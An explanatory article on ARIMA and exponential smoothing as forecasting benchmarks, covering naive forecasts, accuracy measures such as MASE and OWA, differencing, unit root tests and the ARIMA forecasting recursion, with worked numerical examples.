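# ARIMA and exponential smoothing (ETS) as forecasting benchmarks

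## Time series, simple forecasts and how accuracy is measured

ARIMA and exponential smoothing are the two classical families of methods for forecasting a time series, a sequence of observations in time order, such as monthly sales or the daily closing price of a share. In their basic form, both use only the series' past values. ARIMA is short for autoregressive integrated moving average. ETS, for error, trend and season, is the name of the statistical models behind exponential smoothing. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, treats the two families as complementary: exponential smoothing describes the trend and seasonality in the data, while ARIMA describes the autocorrelations, which are the correlations between the series and its own earlier values. Researchers usually compare a new forecasting method with one or both as benchmarks, which are established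 methods whose error on the same data the new method should improve on.

### Origins of the two families

Robert Brown, Charles Holt and Peter Winters developed exponential smoothing in the 1950s and 1960s while building forecasting models for inventories, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods. The simplest version suits a series that moves around a level. Holt added a trend in 1957, and Winters added a seasonal pattern in 1960. These methods began as calculation procedures, and the full family of statistical models behind them dates only from 2002, according to the survey *Operational Research* (2023).

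Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, trace ARIMA to Yule, who introduced autoregressive models (regressions of a series on its own past values) in 1926, and to Slutsky, who introduced moving average models (built from past errors) in 1937. In 1938 Wold combined the two and showed that the combined model can represent a large class of stationary series. Forecasters could make little use of this work until the mid-1960s, when computers able to estimate the coefficients became affordable. Box and Jenkins set out a practical procedure in their 1970 book. The analyst makes the series stationary, uses its autocorrelations to choose how many past values and errors to include, estimates the coefficients and checks whether the remaining errors look random. If they do not, the analyst tries another model.

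### Patterns, autocorrelation and white noise

*Time series decomposition*, a set of course slides from the University of New Mexico, distinguishes three kinds of pattern. A trend is a long-term increase or decrease. A seasonal pattern repeats over a fixed period, such as a year, and the seasonal period, m, is the number of observations in each repetition. A cyclic pattern rises and falls without a fixed period, which makes it much harder to extrapolate.

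Take six observations with a mild upward drift:

100, 104, 103, 108, 110, 109

Their autocorrelation at lag k compares each value with the one k steps before it:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)(y_{t-k}-\bar y)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is the observation at time t, T is the number of observations and $\bar y$ is their mean. For the six values, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 32.2 / 77.3, or 0.42, so high values tend to follow high values. Six observations are far too few to draw a firm conclusion, because a series of this length with no autocorrelation would often give a figure anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.8.

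White noise is a series with a mean of zero, a constant variance and no autocorrelation at any lag. Its past values do not help in a linear forecast of its future values. A good model's errors should therefore look like white noise. If they are still autocorrelated, the model has missed information that a forecaster could have used.

### Stationarity

A time series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. In practice, forecasters look for a constant mean, variance and autocorrelations. A series with a trend is not stationary, and neither is one with a seasonal pattern, because its mean differs between December and June, for example.

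OTexts uses Google's 2015 share price as an example of a series that is not stationary. The price moved to new levels and stayed there. The daily changes in the price, however, look stationary and very much like white noise. A Ljung-Box test, which checks whether white noise could plausibly have produced several autocorrelations taken together (here the first ten), gave a p-value of 0.637, so there was no evidence against white noise. A stationary series can still have clear patterns. The yearly number of Canadian lynx furs traded by the Hudson Bay Company shows strong cycles, but OTexts counts the series as stationary because the timing of the cycles is unpredictable in the long run.

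Stationarity matters because the models have fixed coefficients. Consider about the simplest model that uses the past at all:

$$y_t=c+\phi y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is white noise. The forecaster estimates c and φ once, from past data, and uses those values for all later forecasts. This only makes sense if neighbouring values continue to be related in the same way. When φ lies between −1 and 1, the model also implies a fixed mean, c/(1 − φ), and its forecasts approach that mean as the horizon h (the number of steps ahead) grows. If the series has since moved to another level, the forecasts still approach the old mean.

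Machine learning methods have the same problem. In *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) fitted several of them to a steadily rising series without preparing the data. The predictions became considerably worse later in the test period, where the series had risen above the range of the training data. Differencing relies on the fact that the changes in a series can have a fixed mean even when the series does not. This is true of Google's share price, so a forecaster can model its daily changes and add them back up.

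### Four simple forecasts

The crudest forecasts each need one line of arithmetic. Applied to the six values, they give the following for the seventh.

- **Mean:** the average of all observations, 634 / 6 = 105.67.
- **Naive:** the last observation, 109.
- **Drift:** the last observation plus the average change so far. The series rose by 9 over five steps, or 1.8 a step, so the forecast is 110.8. Slides from the University of New Mexico point out that this equals extending a straight line through the first and last observations.
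- **Seasonal naive:** the last observation from the same season. The six values come with no seasonal period, so there is no such observation to repeat. If they were quarterly figures (m = 4), the forecast would be the third value, 103. If they were monthly (m = 12), the series would be too short.

Each of these is the best possible forecast for some kind of series. As the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* explains, the mean is optimal for white noise around a fixed level, and the naive forecast is optimal for a random walk, in which every value is the previous value plus white noise:

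$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

The drift forecast suits a random walk whose steps have a non-zero average, and the seasonal naive forecast suits a series in which each value equals the value one cycle earlier plus noise.

Simple forecasts can be hard to beat. The same chapter cites a finding by Morlidge that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts were no better than the naive one. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a random walk and forecast it with a neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest. All three did slightly worse than the naive forecast, which no method can beat on a random walk except by luck. Real exchange rates are close to random walks. When the researchers reran Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, on a standard exchange rate dataset, its mean absolute error at a horizon of 720 days was 0.963, compared with 0.694 for the naive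 forecast. The original Autoformer paper had not included the naive forecast in its comparison.

The forecasts so far are point forecasts, which give a single value for each future date. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, often 95%. For the naive forecast, we can calculate it from the past changes, which are +4, −1, +5, +2 and −1. Their root mean square is 3.07. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the seventh value is 109 ± 1.96 × 3.07, or roughly 103 to 115. Four steps ahead, the forecast error is the sum of four independent changes, so its variance is four times as large and the interval is twice as wide, roughly 97 to 121.

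Prediction intervals widen differently for other methods. By the formulas in TAF Society's *Naive Forecasting Methods*, the variance of a seasonal naive forecast rises only when the horizon enters a new seasonal cycle. The variance of a drift forecast has an extra term that grows with the square of the horizon, because the slope is estimated. Four steps ahead, the drift interval is about ±14.6, against ±12.0 for the naive forecast. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the variance is estimated from only five changes.

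### Testing on data the model has not used

Training slides from DHIS2, a health information platform, warn that a close fit to past data is poor evidence of forecasting ability, because a model with enough parameters can fit any series perfectly. Forecasters therefore hold back the end of the series (the test set), fit the model to the earlier part (the training set) and compare its forecasts with the test set.

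Doing this once, from a single starting point, is fixed-origin evaluation. The weakness is that an outlier or a sudden shift in level near the split can make a poor model look better than a good one, as Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, notes. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from successive starting points and averages the errors. The six values are enough to show why that helps. Here are the absolute errors of one-step forecasts from three origins:

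| Data available | Next value | Naive error | Drift error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three values | 108 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| First four values | 110 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| First five values | 109 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| Average | | 2.67 | 2.56 |

From the last origin, the naive forecast is far more accurate than the drift forecast, but it is less accurate from each of the other two. Over all three origins, the two methods are about equally accurate, which is a much more sensible conclusion to draw from so little data than one based on the last origin alone.

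At each new origin, the forecaster can re-estimate the model or feed the new observations into it without re-estimating. Hewamalage and colleagues describe re-estimation as the usual practice for ARIMA and ETS, while machine learning models more often receive the new data and are retrained only occasionally.

Information from the test period can also enter training by accident. The three researchers showed this on a simulated random walk, using a method that splits the series into fast and slow components and forecasts each one. When they split the whole series before setting the test data aside, the slow components carried information about the future, and the method's root mean squared error was 3.12, compared with 3.46 for the naive forecast. When they redid the split at every forecast origin, using only the data available at that point, the error was 5.65. A result that beats the naive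 forecast on a series close to a random walk is therefore suspect.

### Accuracy measures

Write $e_t=y_t-\hat y_t$ for the error of a forecast $\hat y_t$, and let H be the number of test values. Two basic measures are the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum |e_t| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum e_t^2}$$

RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does. It also favours forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes, which minimises squared error, whereas MAE favours the median, which minimises absolute error. Both are in the units of the data, which makes them hard to compare across series. An MAE of 10 is good for a series that averages 1,000 and bad for one that averages 1, so averaging MAE over many unrelated series mostly measures performance on the series with the largest values.

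The symmetric mean absolute percentage error gets rid of the units by dividing each error by the size of the actual value and the forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{200}{H}\sum\frac{|e_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat y_t|}$$

Percentage error is easy to read, but it becomes unreliable when actual values are close to zero. XYZ Homework's *Forecast Evaluation Methods* advises against using it for any scale that includes zero and negative numbers, such as temperatures in Celsius.

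Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error to get around this. They had tried the popular measures on three ordinary series, including monthly Disney share returns and the sales of a lubricant, and kept running into divisions by zero. Of the measures in their comparison, only the new one worked on all three. It divides the MAE by the average error that the naive method makes on the training data:

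$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

For a series without seasonality m is 1, and for a seasonal one the divisor is the error of the seasonal naive method. With the six values the divisor is (4 + 1 + 5 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 2.6. Suppose the next two observations turn out to be 112 and 111. The drift forecasts are 110.8 and 112.6, the absolute errors are 1.2 and 1.6, the MAE is 1.4, and the MASE is 1.4 / 2.6 = 0.54. The other methods compare as follows:

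| Method | Forecasts | MAE | RMSE | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 105.67, 105.67 | 5.83 | 5.85 | 5.37% | 2.24 | 2.35 |
| Naive | 109, 109 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.27% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Drift | 110.8, 112.6 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.25% | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The naive forecast has a MASE of 0.96 here, not 1, because the divisor is its average one-step error in the training data and the numerator is its error on the test data, at whatever horizon the test uses. It is therefore a little loose to read a MASE below 1 as beating the benchmark, as *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) does. At long horizons, a method can have a MASE of 2 and still be much more accurate than the naive forecast. MASE is also undefined if the training data never change, because the divisor is then zero. After a sudden break in the series, the divisor may be a poor guide to how hard the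 test period was to forecast.

The last column gives the overall weighted average (OWA), the score used to rank entries in M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 series. OWA compares a method with Naive2, a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Naive2 divides out the seasonal pattern, repeats the last adjusted value and multiplies the pattern back in. Without seasonality, Naive2 is the same as the naive forecast.

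$$\text{OWA}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

Naive2 has an OWA of exactly 1 by construction, and lower is better. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) gives an example at the scale of M4, in which a method has a MASE of 1.63 against 1.91 for Naive2, and an sMAPE of 12.65% against 13.56%. The ratios are 0.85 and 0.93, which give an OWA of 0.89, about 11% better than Naive2. The formula in *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) averages each measure over all the series before dividing. A method can therefore have an OWA below 1 by doing very well on a minority of difficult series, even if Naive2 beats it on most of the others.

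## Making a series stationary: transformations, differencing and unit root tests

An ARIMA model describes a stationary series, so a forecaster first has to make the data stationary. Usually, a transformation evens out the variance, and differencing then removes changes in the mean.

### Logarithms and Box–Cox transformations

In many series, the fluctuations grow with the level. A shop that sells 100 units one month might sell 110 the next, while a shop ten times as large goes from 1,000 to 1,100. Differencing alone gives changes of 10 and 100. Taking logarithms first makes the changes equal, because a 10% rise adds about 0.095 to the natural logarithm at any level. For small changes, the difference between two logarithms is close to the percentage change. Financial models usually work with these differences, known as log returns (*Transformations*, a chapter of an online textbook).

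Logarithms overcorrect if the fluctuations grow more slowly than the level. The Box–Cox transformation covers the cases in between with a parameter λ. For positive data it is:

$$w_t=\begin{cases}\log y_t & \text{if } \lambda=0\\ (y_t^{\lambda}-1)/\lambda & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With λ = 1, the Box-Cox transformation only subtracts 1 from every value, and as λ approaches 0 it approaches the logarithm. With λ = 0.5, which amounts to taking square roots, the two rises above become 0.98 and 3.09. The forecaster looks for the λ that makes the fluctuations about equally large throughout the series, and software can automate the search.

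The forecaster later has to reverse the transformation. R Documentation's *BoxCox* notes that a plain reversal gives the median of the possible outcomes, which can differ from their mean. Suppose the logarithm of the next value is normally distributed around log 100 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The median outcome is then 100, but the mean is 104.6, because the high outcomes are further from 100 than the low ones. Since forecasting the mean minimises expected squared error, a benchmark model fitted to logarithms and scored by RMSE is at a slight disadvantage unless the forecaster adjusts its forecasts from the median to the mean.

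### Differencing and the backshift operator

A first difference is the change from one observation to the next. The backshift operator $B$ moves a series back by one step, so $By_t=y_{t-1}$, and the first difference $y_t-By_t$ can be written compactly as $(1-B)y_t$. Higher powers of $B$ move the series back further, so $B^2y_t=y_{t-2}$, and for monthly data $B^{12}y_t$ is the value in the same month of the previous year.

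Here are the usual differences for the six values from the previous section (100, 104, 103, 108, 110, 109). The last two rows use m = 4, as if the values were quarterly.

| Difference | Written out | Backshift notation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $y_t-y_{t-1}$ | $(1-B)y_t$ | 4, −1, 5, 2, −1 |
| Second | $y_t-2y_{t-1}+y_{t-2}$ | $(1-B)^2y_t$ | −5, 6, −3, −3 |
| Seasonal | $y_t-y_{t-m}$ | $(1-B^m)y_t$ | 10, 5 |
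| Seasonal and first | $y_t-y_{t-1}-y_{t-m}+y_{t-m-1}$ | $(1-B)(1-B^m)y_t$ | −5 |

The second difference is the change in the changes. Each difference removes observations from the start of the series, and taking both a seasonal and a first difference leaves only one of the six observations.

B follows the ordinary rules of algebra, so multiplying out the brackets gives the formula in the last row:

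$$(1-B)(1-B^m)=1-B-B^m+B^{m+1}$$

It also follows that the order of the two differences makes no difference to the result. OTexts still recommends taking the seasonal one first, because the series is sometimes stationary after that and needs no further differencing. The algebra explains why:

$$1-B^m=(1-B)(1+B+\dots+B^{m-1})$$

A seasonal difference contains a first difference, so it removes a straight-line trend along with the seasonal pattern. A first difference turns the line a + bt into the constant b, and a seasonal difference turns it into mb, where m is the seasonal period. A quadratic trend takes two first differences. According to OTexts, more than two are almost never necessary in practice.

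How much to difference a series is partly a matter of judgement. OTexts applies logarithms and a seasonal difference to the monthly sales of two kinds of drug in Australia. It stops there for antidiabetic drugs but also takes a first difference for corticosteroids, whose seasonal differences still look somewhat non-stationary. The two sets of seasonal differences do not behave very differently, though, and the textbook notes that an analyst could have made the opposite choice in either case.

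### Random walks and unit roots

In the model $y_t=\phi y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, a shock of 1 today adds φ<sup>k</sup> to the series k steps later. After ten steps, this effect is 0.001 if φ = 0.5 and 0.35 if φ = 0.9. If φ = 1, the model is a random walk and the effect is still 1, so every shock is permanent. The shocks add up, so the variance grows without limit, as it did for the naive forecast.

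The term "unit root" comes from writing the model as $(1-\phi B)y_t=\varepsilon_t$ and replacing B with an ordinary number z. The polynomial 1 − φz is zero at z = 1/φ, and this root equals one exactly when φ = 1. The same check works for longer models. Take

$$y_t=1.5y_{t-1}-0.5y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$$

The AR(2) model yₜ = 1.5yₜ₋₁ − 0.5yₜ₋₂ + εₜ has the polynomial 1 − 1.5z + 0.5z², which factors into (1 − z)(1 − 0.5z). The factor (1 − z) gives a unit root at z = 1. It also corresponds to a first difference, so differencing the series once removes the unit root and leaves changes that follow a stationary AR(1) model with φ = 0.5. A series with two unit roots needs two differences.

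Differencing does not remove every kind of non-stationarity. In an AR(1) process with φ = 1.1, the effect of each shock grows over time, and the differenced series explodes just as the original does.

### Fixed trends and random walks with drift

Two quite different models can produce a series that rises by b per step on average:

$$\text{Fixed trend: } y_t=a+bt+u_t \qquad\qquad \text{Random walk with drift: } y_t=b+y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

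Here $u_t$ is a stationary deviation from the line. Subtracting the line makes the first series stationary, so economists call it trend-stationary. They call the second series difference-stationary. Agiakloglou credits these terms to Nelson and Plosser, whose 1982 study of US economic series started a long debate over which model fits those series.

After a shock, a trend-stationary series returns to its line, while a random walk with drift continues from wherever the shock left it. The sixth value was 109, but a least-squares line through all six values gives 110.5. The line's forecast of 112.5 for the seventh value is based on the shortfall disappearing, while the drift forecast of 110.8 treats it as permanent. If the line is known, the error variance of the fixed-trend forecast levels off at the variance of $u_t$, but for a random walk it keeps growing with the horizon.

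Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, showed that a line fitted to a random walk typically appears to explain about 44% of the variation, however long the series, even if the random walk has no drift. Standard tests are also strongly biased towards finding a trend. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) showed that the residuals from such a line appear to follow a cycle 0.83 times as long as the sample, or about 83 months in 100 months of data. A model fitted to these residuals would forecast a turning point that exists only because of the detrending.

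The opposite mistake is to difference a trend-stationary series. Its cost is easy to calculate if $u_t$ follows the model above with coefficient φ and the forecaster knows the parameters. At horizon h, the correct forecast has an error variance of (1 − φ<sup>2h</sup>) times the variance of $u_t$. Adding the drift to the last observation gives 2(1 − φ<sup>h</sup>) times that variance. The second divided by the first is 2/(1 + φ<sup>h</sup>):

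| φ | 1 step ahead | 10 steps ahead | 50 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.48 | 1.99 |
| 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.64 |

Wrongly differencing a persistent series barely increases the forecast error variance at short horizons but doubles it at long ones. Diebold and Kilian (1997), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, found the same limiting ratio of 2 in simulations with large samples.

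### Over-differencing

The simplest case of too much differencing is a series that was white noise to begin with. Its first difference is:

$$y'_t=\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Differencing white noise $\varepsilon_t$ gives $\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t-1}$. This is a moving average model of order one, or MA(1), which has the general form $\varepsilon_t+\theta\varepsilon_{t-1}$, with θ = −1. If the original series has variance σ², the differences have variance 2σ². Neighbouring differences share one shock with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ² and their autocorrelation is −0.5, whereas the original values were uncorrelated.

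The model is also non-invertible, because a forecaster would have to weight all past differences equally, however old they are, to recover the latest shock. An estimated θ close to −1 is therefore a warning that the series may have been differenced once too often.

In the six-value example, the variance is 15.5 for the original values, 7.7 for the first differences and 24.3 for the second differences. The second differences have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.51, close to the −0.5 that over-differencing produces. Four second differences are too few to prove much, but their higher variance and negative autocorrelation both suggest stopping at one difference.

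A fall in variance after differencing is weak evidence that the series needed differencing. Differencing a stationary AR(1) series with coefficient φ multiplies its variance by 2(1 − φ), so the variance falls whenever φ is above 0.5, even though the series has no unit root.

### Tests for the number of first differences

Unit root tests offer a more formal way to decide. The automatic ARIMA procedure in OTexts relies on the KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin. The test treats a series as the sum of a stationary part and a random walk, with an optional trend line. Its null hypothesis is that the steps of the random walk have zero variance, which means that the series is stationary. Let $S_t$ be the running total of the deviations from the mean up to time t:

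$$\text{KPSS}=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t^2}{T^2\,\hat V}$$

$\hat V$ estimates the variance of the series, allowing for autocorrelation. In a stationary series, positive and negative deviations from the mean soon cancel out, so their running total stays small. A series that wanders stays on one side of its mean for long periods, so the total builds up.

For the six values, the deviations from the mean are −5.67, −1.67, −2.67, 2.33, 4.33 and 3.33. The running totals are −5.67, −7.33, −10, −7.67, −3.33 and 0, and their squares add up to 255.8. With no allowance for autocorrelation, $\hat V$ is 12.9 and the statistic is 0.55. For the first differences it is 0.13. *kpsstest* (Kagalwala, 2022) gives large-sample critical values of 0.347 at the 10% level, 0.461 at 5% and 0.744 at 1%. By these values, the test would reject stationarity at the 5% level before differencing but not after, although the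 critical values assume a much longer series.

Google's 2015 share price is a more realistic example. OTexts reports a KPSS statistic of 3.56 for the price, far above the 1% critical value, and 0.0989 for its daily changes, well below the 10% critical value. The procedure differences the series and repeats the test until stationarity is no longer rejected, so this series is differenced once.

These critical values are for the test of stationarity around a constant level. This version also tends to reject stationarity for a series with a fixed trend, because the trend alone makes the running totals large. A program that uses it will therefore often difference a trend-stationary series, the mistake described above that harms long-horizon forecasts. A second version allows for a trend line under the null hypothesis and has a 5% critical value of 0.148.

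The Dickey–Fuller test has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series has a unit root. It regresses each change on the previous level:

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=(\phi-1)y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

If a series tends to return to its mean, high values tend to be followed by falls, so the coefficient on the previous value is negative. With a unit root, the coefficient is zero and its estimate does not follow the usual t-distribution, so the Dickey–Fuller test needs its own critical values. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test adds earlier changes in the series to the regression to account for further autocorrelation. Both tests have versions that allow for a constant or a trend. In *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length*, Arltová and Fedorová (2016) explain that adding too few earlier changes leaves autocorrelation that distorts the ADF test, while adding too many reduces its power.

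The choice of null hypothesis matters most when the data are uninformative, because a test then usually fails to reject its null. Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt, in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*, argued that this could explain why economists kept finding unit roots in economic series. One response is to run both a standard unit root test and the KPSS test, whose null is stationarity. This combination seemed to reduce the number of wrong conclusions in simulations by Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*. The ARIMA chapter of the textbook that contains *Transformations* reports that the two kinds of test agree for a long record of sunspot numbers, since the ADF test rejects a unit root (p ≤ 0.01) and the KPSS test does not reject stationarity.

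### How reliable the tests are on short series

Arltová and Fedorová measured how often the tests are correct. They simulated 3,000 stationary series for each value of φ from 0.01 to 0.99 and tested them at four lengths. With 25 observations, the ADF test correctly rejected a unit root at most about 70% of the time, even when φ was below 0.15. Once φ exceeded 0.3, it missed stationarity more often than it detected it. With 100 observations, it was almost always correct up to φ = 0.6, and with 500, up to φ = 0.9, but its power fell sharply above those values.

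KPSS correctly classified about 95% of the series with φ below 0.2 as stationary, but it wrongly rejected stationarity more often as φ rose. Both tests therefore tend to lead to differencing when a series is persistent, despite their opposite null hypotheses.

Differencing can improve forecasts even when a series has no unit root. Diebold and Kilian simulated series around a trend, modelled on US output, and compared three strategies: always difference, never difference, or let a Dickey–Fuller test decide. When the autoregressive coefficient φ was 0.99, differencing was strictly wrong but still gave more accurate forecasts than the correct model in samples of up to about 600 observations. The correct model needs an estimate of φ, which is biased downwards in small samples and occasionally exceeds 1, making long-range forecasts absurd. Differencing avoids both problems by fixing φ at 1.

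Using a unit root test to decide whether to difference worked at least about as well as always differencing for almost all sample sizes and horizons, and often better than never differencing. When the test had low power, it usually led to the differenced model, which tended to forecast well in those cases. The exception was small and moderate samples at long horizons with φ around 0.9, where the test too often failed to detect that the series was stationary. For quarterly data, Diebold and Kilian recommended the test when φ is 0.97 or higher and the fixed-trend model otherwise. These results come from simple simulated series with a stable trend. Makridakis and Hibon compared detrending and differencing on real competition data.

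### The rule for seasonal differences

For seasonal differences, the procedure in OTexts uses a measure of seasonal strength instead of a hypothesis test. It splits the series into a trend, a seasonal component S and a remainder R, and calculates:

$$F_S=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(S+R)}\right)$$

A value near 0 means almost no seasonality, and a value near 1 means that the seasonal pattern accounts for nearly all the variation around the trend. If the value is 0.64 or above, the procedure takes one seasonal difference and then applies the KPSS test to the result. For the logarithm of Australian retail turnover, this leads to one seasonal difference and one first difference.

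The threshold was set empirically and has no theoretical basis. According to *Functions to estimate the number of differences required*, the documentation of an R function, it is the value that minimised the MASE of automatic ARIMA forecasts on the series of M4 and an earlier competition, M3. An automatic ARIMA benchmark on either dataset therefore uses a setting tuned on that dataset, though a single number chosen across so many series can hardly give it much advantage.

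A seasonal pattern can also be strong without changing from year to year. If December is always 20 units above average, F<sub>S</sub> can be close to 1 even though a fixed set of monthly effects would describe the pattern better than a seasonal difference. The same R function offers alternatives that address this directly, including the Canova–Hansen test, whose null hypothesis is that the pattern is fixed.

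### Comparing AIC across orders of differencing

It would be simpler to fit models with different numbers of differences and let a single score choose between them. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) is such a score, and lower is better:

$$\text{AIC}=-2\log L+2k$$

L is the likelihood, the probability density that the fitted model assigns to the data, and k is the number of estimated parameters. Forecasters normally set the number of differences first, then use AIC, or its small-sample version AICc, to choose how many past values and errors to include.

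The reason is that differencing changes the data used to compute the likelihood L. A series of 100 observations has only 99 first differences, so the likelihood of the differenced model omits one observation. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3, each observation adds about 5 to −2 log L on average. Omitting one therefore gives the differenced model an advantage of roughly 5 points, more than the 2-point penalty for an extra parameter. The advantage also depends on the units. If the forecaster records the same series in thousands, the standard deviation becomes 0.003, each observation adds about −9 on average, and the advantage switches to the undifferenced model.

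*On differencing of ARIMA in state space* (Svetunkov, 2026) explains how to avoid the problem. A state space model describes a series through hidden components, such as its current level, which it updates at each step. Differencing is part of the model in this form, so the forecaster does not difference the data beforehand. In the notation ARIMA(p,d,q), p is the number of past values, d the number of differences and q the number of past errors. ARIMA(0,1,1) has one component and ARIMA(0,2,1) has two. Each component needs a starting value, which the program estimates and counts in k, the number of parameters. Both models then have a likelihood for all 100 observations, and the model with more differences gets a larger penalty because it has an extra starting value.

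The method is available in Svetunkov's smooth software for R and Python, and Svetunkov traces it back more than ten years, to an algorithm for a forecasting company. The warning still applies to conventional ARIMA programs, including the widely used forecast package in R and statsforecast in Python. A valid comparison does not guarantee a better choice, so whether AIC picks the number of differences more accurately than KPSS needs to be tested on held-out data.

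## How an ARIMA model forecasts by recursion

Differencing makes a series stationary but usually leaves some autocorrelation in it. An ARIMA model describes that autocorrelation with an equation in which each value depends on earlier values and earlier errors. To forecast, we apply the equation one step at a time, using each forecast as an input to the next.

### Autoregressive and moving average terms

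Write $y'_t$ for the series after differencing, or for the original series if it needed none. An autoregressive model of order p, or AR(p), regresses the series on its own last p values:

$$y'_t=c+\phi_1y'_{t-1}+\dots+\phi_py'_{t-p}+\varepsilon_t$$

The white noise term $\varepsilon_t$, called the innovation, is the part of an observation that the model could not predict one step ahead. *Introduction to ARIMA models* (Nau, 2014) compares autoregressive behaviour to a restoring force that pulls the series back towards its mean. In an AR(1) model with a negative φ, the series overshoots the mean, so it tends to alternate between values above and below it.

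A moving average model of order q, or MA(q), uses past innovations instead of past values:

$$y'_t=c+\varepsilon_t+\theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1}+\dots+\theta_q\varepsilon_{t-q}$$

In an MA(1) model with θ = 0.8, 80% of this month's shock carries over into next month and none into the month after, whereas a shock to a stationary AR(1) series fades gradually. Although MA stands for "moving average", the model does not smooth a series by averaging neighbouring values.

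An ARIMA(p,d,q) model has both kinds of term and d differences. In backshift notation it is:

$$(1-\phi_1B-\dots-\phi_pB^p)(1-B)^dy_t=c+(1+\theta_1B+\dots+\theta_qB^q)\varepsilon_t$$

Several simple forecasts are special cases of ARIMA models. ARIMA(0,0,0) with a constant gives the mean forecast, ARIMA(0,1,0) the naive forecast, and ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant the drift forecast.

Nau's advice is that one type of term is usually enough. Using both can produce terms that cancel. Wheeler and Ionides (2023), in *Likelihood Based Inference for ARMA Models*, give this pair:

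$$y_t=\tfrac13y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t+\tfrac23\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

$$y_t=\tfrac56y_{t-1}-\tfrac16y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t+\tfrac16\varepsilon_{t-1}-\tfrac13\varepsilon_{t-2}$$

The longer equation is the shorter one with both sides multiplied by (1 − 0.5B), so the two cannot be distinguished with any amount of data.

### Stationarity and invertibility

The coefficients have to satisfy two sets of conditions. Stationarity restricts the autoregressive coefficients, so that the effect of a shock fades. Invertibility restricts the moving average coefficients, so that a forecaster can recover the innovations mainly from recent data. For orders 1 and 2, the conditions in OTexts amount to these:

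| Model | Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | −1 < φ₁ < 1 | Shocks that last for ever or grow |
| AR(2) | φ₁ + φ₂ < 1 | Shocks that shift the level for good, as with a unit root |
| | φ₂ − φ₁ < 1 | Swings that change sign at every step and never fade |
| | φ₂ > −1 | Longer cycles that never fade |
| MA(1) | −1 < θ₁ < 1 | Old observations counting as much as recent ones, or more |
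| MA(2) | θ₁ + θ₂ > −1 | The same, including the case that over-differencing produces |
| | θ₁ − θ₂ < 1 | The same, with weights that alternate in sign |
| | θ₂ < 1 | The same, with weights that follow a cycle |

The reason for invertibility is easiest to see in an MA(1) model without a constant. Nobody observes the innovations, so the forecaster has to work them out from the data:

$$\varepsilon_t=y_t-\theta y_{t-1}+\theta^2y_{t-2}-\theta^3y_{t-3}+\dots$$

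With θ = 0.5, the weights are 1, −0.5, 0.25, …, so distant observations have little effect. With θ = 2, they are 1, −2, 4, −8, …, and an observation from ten periods ago has a weight of 1,024. The lag-1 autocorrelation of an MA(1) series is θ/(1 + θ²), which is 0.4 for both values of θ, so both models fit the autocorrelations equally well and the forecaster can use the invertible one, θ = 0.5.

An AR(2) model can also produce cycles longer than two steps, which an AR(1) model cannot, when φ₁² + 4φ₂ is negative. OTexts fits an ARIMA(2,0,1) model to Egypt's annual exports as a share of GDP, with φ₁ = 1.68 and φ₂ = −0.80. The forecasts swing around a mean of about 20% of GDP in a cycle of roughly 17 years, and the swings shrink by about a tenth each year.

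### The forecasting recursion

OTexts sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. Multiply out the equation and put $y_t$ alone on the left.
2. Replace t by T + h, where T is the time of the last observation and h is the horizon.
3. On the right, replace future innovations by zero, past innovations by the residuals (their estimates) and future values by their own forecasts.

We start with h = 1 and repeat the steps for h = 2, 3 and so on. We replace each future innovation with zero because its mean is zero and the past contains no information about it. The result is the expected value of the series given its past. Gu (2024), in *Forecasting*, proves that no other forecast has a lower mean squared error if the model is correct.

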